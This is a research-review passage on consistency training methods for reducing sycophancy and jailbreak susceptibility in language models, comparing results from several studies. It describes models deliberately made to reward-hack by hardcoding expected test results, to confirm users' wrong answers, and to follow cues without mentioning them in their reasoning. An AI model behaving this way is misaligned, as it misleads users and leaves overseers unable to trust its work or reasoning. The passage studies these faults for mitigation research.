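The model picks a particular wrong answer more often when a cue points to it. On question sets not used in training, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this increase from 23 to 3 percentage points. The increase was 16 points for a control model trained on the same amount of its own text without cues, so further training on its own answers accounts for about a third of the improvement.

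The researchers also read 971 responses to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Before training, 27.2% of the responses were coherent arguments for the wrong answer that the cue favoured, and BCT reduced this to 15.1%. In one of these arguments, GPT-3.5 claimed that a falling stock of capital goods, rather than investment tax credits, would be a source of economic growth, because the fall might mean that businesses were buying newer technology. A person grading the response could easily accept this. BCT requires only a version of the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to judge the argument.

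### Transfer to other cues

Chua and colleagues trained only on suggested answers but tested eight other cues. The table gives the effect of each cue in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the figure is how often the answer changed.

| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
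| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the right answer in each worked example | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Worked examples that judge bets by their outcomes | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

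The average for the eight untrained cues fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. This is real transfer, since a pattern of black squares has little in common with a user's opinion. But the transfer was uneven, and BCT did not reduce the effect of option order, perhaps because there is no cue text to ignore. Researchers also could not train on this cue in the usual way, because a list of options always has some order.

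Varied wording helped, as varied edits did in inference. When Chua and colleagues trained on a single wording of the cue, the effect of the untrained cues fell by 20% instead of 37%. (The control's reduction was 12%.)

They then tested whether BCT had made GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases, using ten rewordings each of 600 questions. They measured the spread of answers in bits, where zero means that all ten answers agree. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after either BCT or the control training. GPT-4's was 0.76, so there was room to improve. BCT had taught GPT-3.5 to disregard several kinds of misleading text, but it hadn't made the model's answers depend less on how a question was worded.

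*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training Google's Gemma 3 27B on one problem affected its behavior on less similar ones. Training the model to refuse harmful requests consistently also reduced sycophancy, although the training data contained no sycophantic prompts. Gemma also tends to write text that resembles distress after its work is repeatedly rejected. BCT stopped this by training it to stay calm and keep engaging, but made it worse at declining dangerous requests, where continuing to engage is the wrong response. The researchers chose their most successful models for these tests, so the results show that transfer can help or harm, but not how often it does either.

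### Effects on other abilities

After BCT, GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control's accuracy fell to 61.1%, so the cues were not responsible for the drop. But on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore some text it should have used.

Training on a whole saved response could also teach a model to leave a cue out of its reasoning while still following it. Chua and colleagues checked responses in which the model had followed a suggested answer, and found that 4% mentioned the suggestion before training and none did afterwards. The drop is small, but fewer mentions make it harder to tell from the reasoning what influenced an answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) proposes a method that matches how often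 a behaviour occurs with and without the cue, instead of matching the full text.

### Matching activations instead of outputs

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word piece. Activation consistency training (ACT) pushes the activations for the prompt with the cue towards those for the clean prompt:

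$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here x is the clean prompt, h is the activation at position t and layer l, h⁰ is the same activation in the model before training, and the average covers all layers and the matching positions. The loss doesn't involve a response. Irpan and colleagues applied ACT only to the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. In the oil-spill example, if the user's remark came before the question, ACT would match the activations for the question and its options.

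Researchers first tested whether giving a model its activations from a clean prompt would help it ignore a suggested wrong answer. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing such a suggestion, but replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement.

The next table shows how often each trained model avoided the user's wrong answer, with its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions in brackets. The "old answers" column gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues' study.

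| Model | Untrained | Old answers | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.8 (52.8) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 70.3 (77.3) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 64.0 (65.3) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 73.0 (79.7) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 81.4 (66.4) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

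BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. Both improved the Gemma models by 9 to 15 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, had less room to improve, and ACT's gain there is too small to distinguish from chance. The study has no control trained only on clean prompts, although such training had produced part of the gain for GPT-3.5. Both methods also made models refuse harmful requests more reliably. BCT had the larger effect but caused more refusals of harmless requests.

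The similar scores seem to come from different changes inside the model. During BCT, the activations for the two prompts in Gemma 3 4B moved further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues also tried two other methods that match internal quantities. Both changed the model in much the same way as ACT, and differently from BCT.

### New answers or a fixed dataset

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for generating new target answers with the model being trained. Developers change their guidelines for how a model should respond, and fine-tuning on an old dataset would train the model to follow the old ones. An old dataset may also contain answers from a weaker model, which the new model learns to imitate.

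Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrates the second problem. After training on GPT-3.5's answers, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic, whereas training on its own answers lowered its accuracy by only about one point. GPT-3.5's answers did not reduce Gemma 2 27B's accuracy, however. In the refusal experiments, where the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on MMLU, compared with 85.4% after training on its own answers. The damage therefore seems to depend on how far the older model lags behind. The first problem follows from the design of the method, and the researchers did not test it separately.

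### On-policy consistency training

In BCT, the saved answers are fresh at the start but stay the same while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write new responses throughout training. They use two copies of the model. The *student* sees the oil-spill question with the cue and writes a response, perhaps beginning to argue that oil breaks down. The *teacher*, which never changes, sees the clean prompt and calculates how probable each word of the student's response would be. Training then adjusts the student to reduce the difference

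$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where y_t is the next word or word piece, y_{<t} is the response so far, and π_θ and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives the answer "B" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The difference is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "B" less likely. Averaged over the student's responses, this is one direction of the KL divergence used in the ParaRel penalty, but here only one side can move.

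Supervised fine-tuning on saved answers, as in BCT, trains a model to continue text that was sound from the start. In use, the model continues its own text, which may already have begun to favour the user's answer. On-policy training gives it practice at this. Han and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on saved answers also leads models to memorise surface features of the training examples.

The table shows how often three models chose the wrong answer the user had suggested. The figure in brackets is the part due to the suggestion, after subtracting how often the model chose that answer without the suggestion.

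| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 (10.3) | 12.9 (6.6) | 8.6 (2.5) |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 (13.3) | 12.0 (6.6) | 8.9 (3.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 (5.6) | 8.7 (3.3) | 6.7 (1.2) |
| Average | 15.4 (9.7) | 11.2 (5.5) | 8.1 (2.4) |

The headline averages of 15.4%, 11.2% and 8.1% understate the difference because they include five or six points of ordinary mistakes. On-policy training removed about three quarters of the suggestion's effect, and fine-tuning removed a little over two fifths. But 10% to 13% of answers still changed when the suggestion was added, some of them to options the user had not mentioned.

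In one test question about risk factors for lung cancer, the prompt included a claim that a leading expert favoured the answer "saturated fat". The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B first identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat because the user had cited an expert. The on-policy version chose the correct answer.

Every suggestion in this study was meant to be wrong, in both training and the test, so a model could have learned simply to avoid whatever the user suggests. The bracketed figures make this unlikely, because they would be negative if the model chose the suggested answer less often than it does on clean prompts. The test used new questions and new wordings of the suggestion, but no other kind of cue, so it provides no evidence on the wider transfer that Chua and colleagues found.

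The comparison also didn't control for computation. The student generated four responses to each prompt at every training step, whereas fine-tuning used one saved response per question. On-policy training to reduce sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, while fine-tuning took about two and a half.

Han and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered a model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 28 points, and that their on-policy method largely avoids such losses. The figure probably refers to gpt-oss-20b, which lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability after fine-tuning against sycophancy, but no more than about 7 with the on-policy method. Some of that damage may come from the saved responses used for fine-tuning. An earlier version of the fine-tuned model had collapsed because some responses contained no reasoning, and the researchers had to remove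 almost 2,000 examples. The on-policy method did not always prevent large losses. After refusal training, Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 80.8% to 59.2% with the on-policy method and to 57.4% with fine-tuning.

### Starting from a misaligned model

These studies began with chat models that mostly behaved well when no cue was present. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, began with models that did not. (The ICML conference lists the paper as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.) They fine-tuned seven open models to have one of four faults, which produced 108 deliberately misaligned models:

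- Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many topics after training on one, here risky financial advice.
- The spurious correlation was a link between mentions of ambiance and good ratings in the CEBaB restaurant reviews.
- For sycophancy, the models trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, confirming users' answers that were always right. They went on to confirm wrong answers too, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18. (The right answer is 6.)

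Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model writes its own training answers. It may produce three answers and keep the one it rates most probable, revise a draft, or keep an answer only if it gives the same one in another format. These five methods train a model to give consistent answers across samples, drafts or formats, but they don't remove any cue from the prompt.

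| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change, ACT | Average change, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The increase with BCT could be due to chance, since sycophancy decreased in 7 of its 20 runs, but with ACT it decreased in only 2 of 20. The reduction in reward hacking may not hold for larger models. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the five self-labelling methods never reduced reward hacking and raised it by 23 points on average.

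### The explanation by distribution shift

Africa and Mani first considered whether the methods select bad answers. Suppose half of a model's answers get high scores, and 80% of these are sycophantic, compared with 60% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is then sycophantic 70% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers is in the high-scoring half 87.5% of the time, so it is sycophantic 77.5% of the time, and training on such answers would make the model more sycophantic. If both halves were equally sycophantic, selecting the highest-scoring answer would not change the rate of sycophancy.

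In most of their experiments, high-scoring answers were about as misaligned as low-scoring ones. For reward hacking, one self-labelling method worked best when it had only one answer to choose from. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the main effects to a *distribution shift*, meaning the new training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. Fine-tuning on them moves the model towards their content and style, whichever candidates the method selects.

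The effect then depends on how stable the fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms, and training on a new set of answers tends to disrupt it. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which remains in the new answers and is strengthened by training on them. As evidence, the training answers written by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

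A control experiment supports only part of this account. Africa and Mani had models write their single most likely answer to each prompt and trained them on it, with no selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so a shift towards self-written text is enough to explain those improvements. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points on average, whereas revising drafts raised it by 7.8. Selection or revision therefore seems to matter for sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that scores barely predict misalignment. Africa and Mani say a complete causal account is still missing.

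### Why the results on sycophancy differ

Most of the conflict disappears once one compares where each model started and what it learned to imitate.

| Study | Starting model | Training target | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Ordinary chat model | Its own answer without the cue | Decreased |
| Irpan and colleagues | Ordinary chat models | Their own answers or activations without the cue | Decreased |
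| Han and colleagues | Ordinary chat models | A frozen copy's probabilities without the cue | Decreased |
| Africa and Mani, five methods | Models trained to confirm users' answers | Their own selected or revised answers | Usually increased |
| Africa and Mani, BCT and ACT | Models trained to confirm users' answers | Their own outputs or activations without the cue | Increased, not significantly for BCT |

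Consistency training spreads whatever behaviour the target contains. When the prompt contains no opinion, an ordinary chat model has nothing to defer to, so its answer makes a good target. The five self-labelling methods lack this safeguard, so a model that has learned to confirm what users say can generate more confirmations as its own training data. The effect also depends on the starting model. On Llama 3.1 8B, these methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version, which had only been pretrained before the researchers made it sycophantic. The average change was −0.2 points in the version that Meta had already trained as a chat model.

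Africa and Mani give a similar explanation for the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results, saying that their models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. This explanation fits their own BCT and ACT experiments less well, because the clean prompt in the example they print contains no answer for the model to agree with. It asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14.

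Damage from the training is a more likely cause. Their ACT models averaged 28% on MMLU and their BCT models 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A model that can no longer work out a divisor will struggle to correct a user. The large reductions in reward hacking are also less impressive given this damage, because exploiting a test takes some ability too. Their version of BCT also differed from that of Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned on complete saved answers. According to the appendix, theirs matched the model's word probabilities where the two prompts overlap.

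The results from the five self-labelling methods are therefore the better evidence for the objection. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to pick the best of several answers, as many developers do, sycophancy decreased in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. For BCT and ACT, the risk comes from the clean answers. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to prompts that the model already handled safely. Someone has to define and check good behaviour for that filter, so the methods depend more on human judgement than the lack of an answer key suggests.
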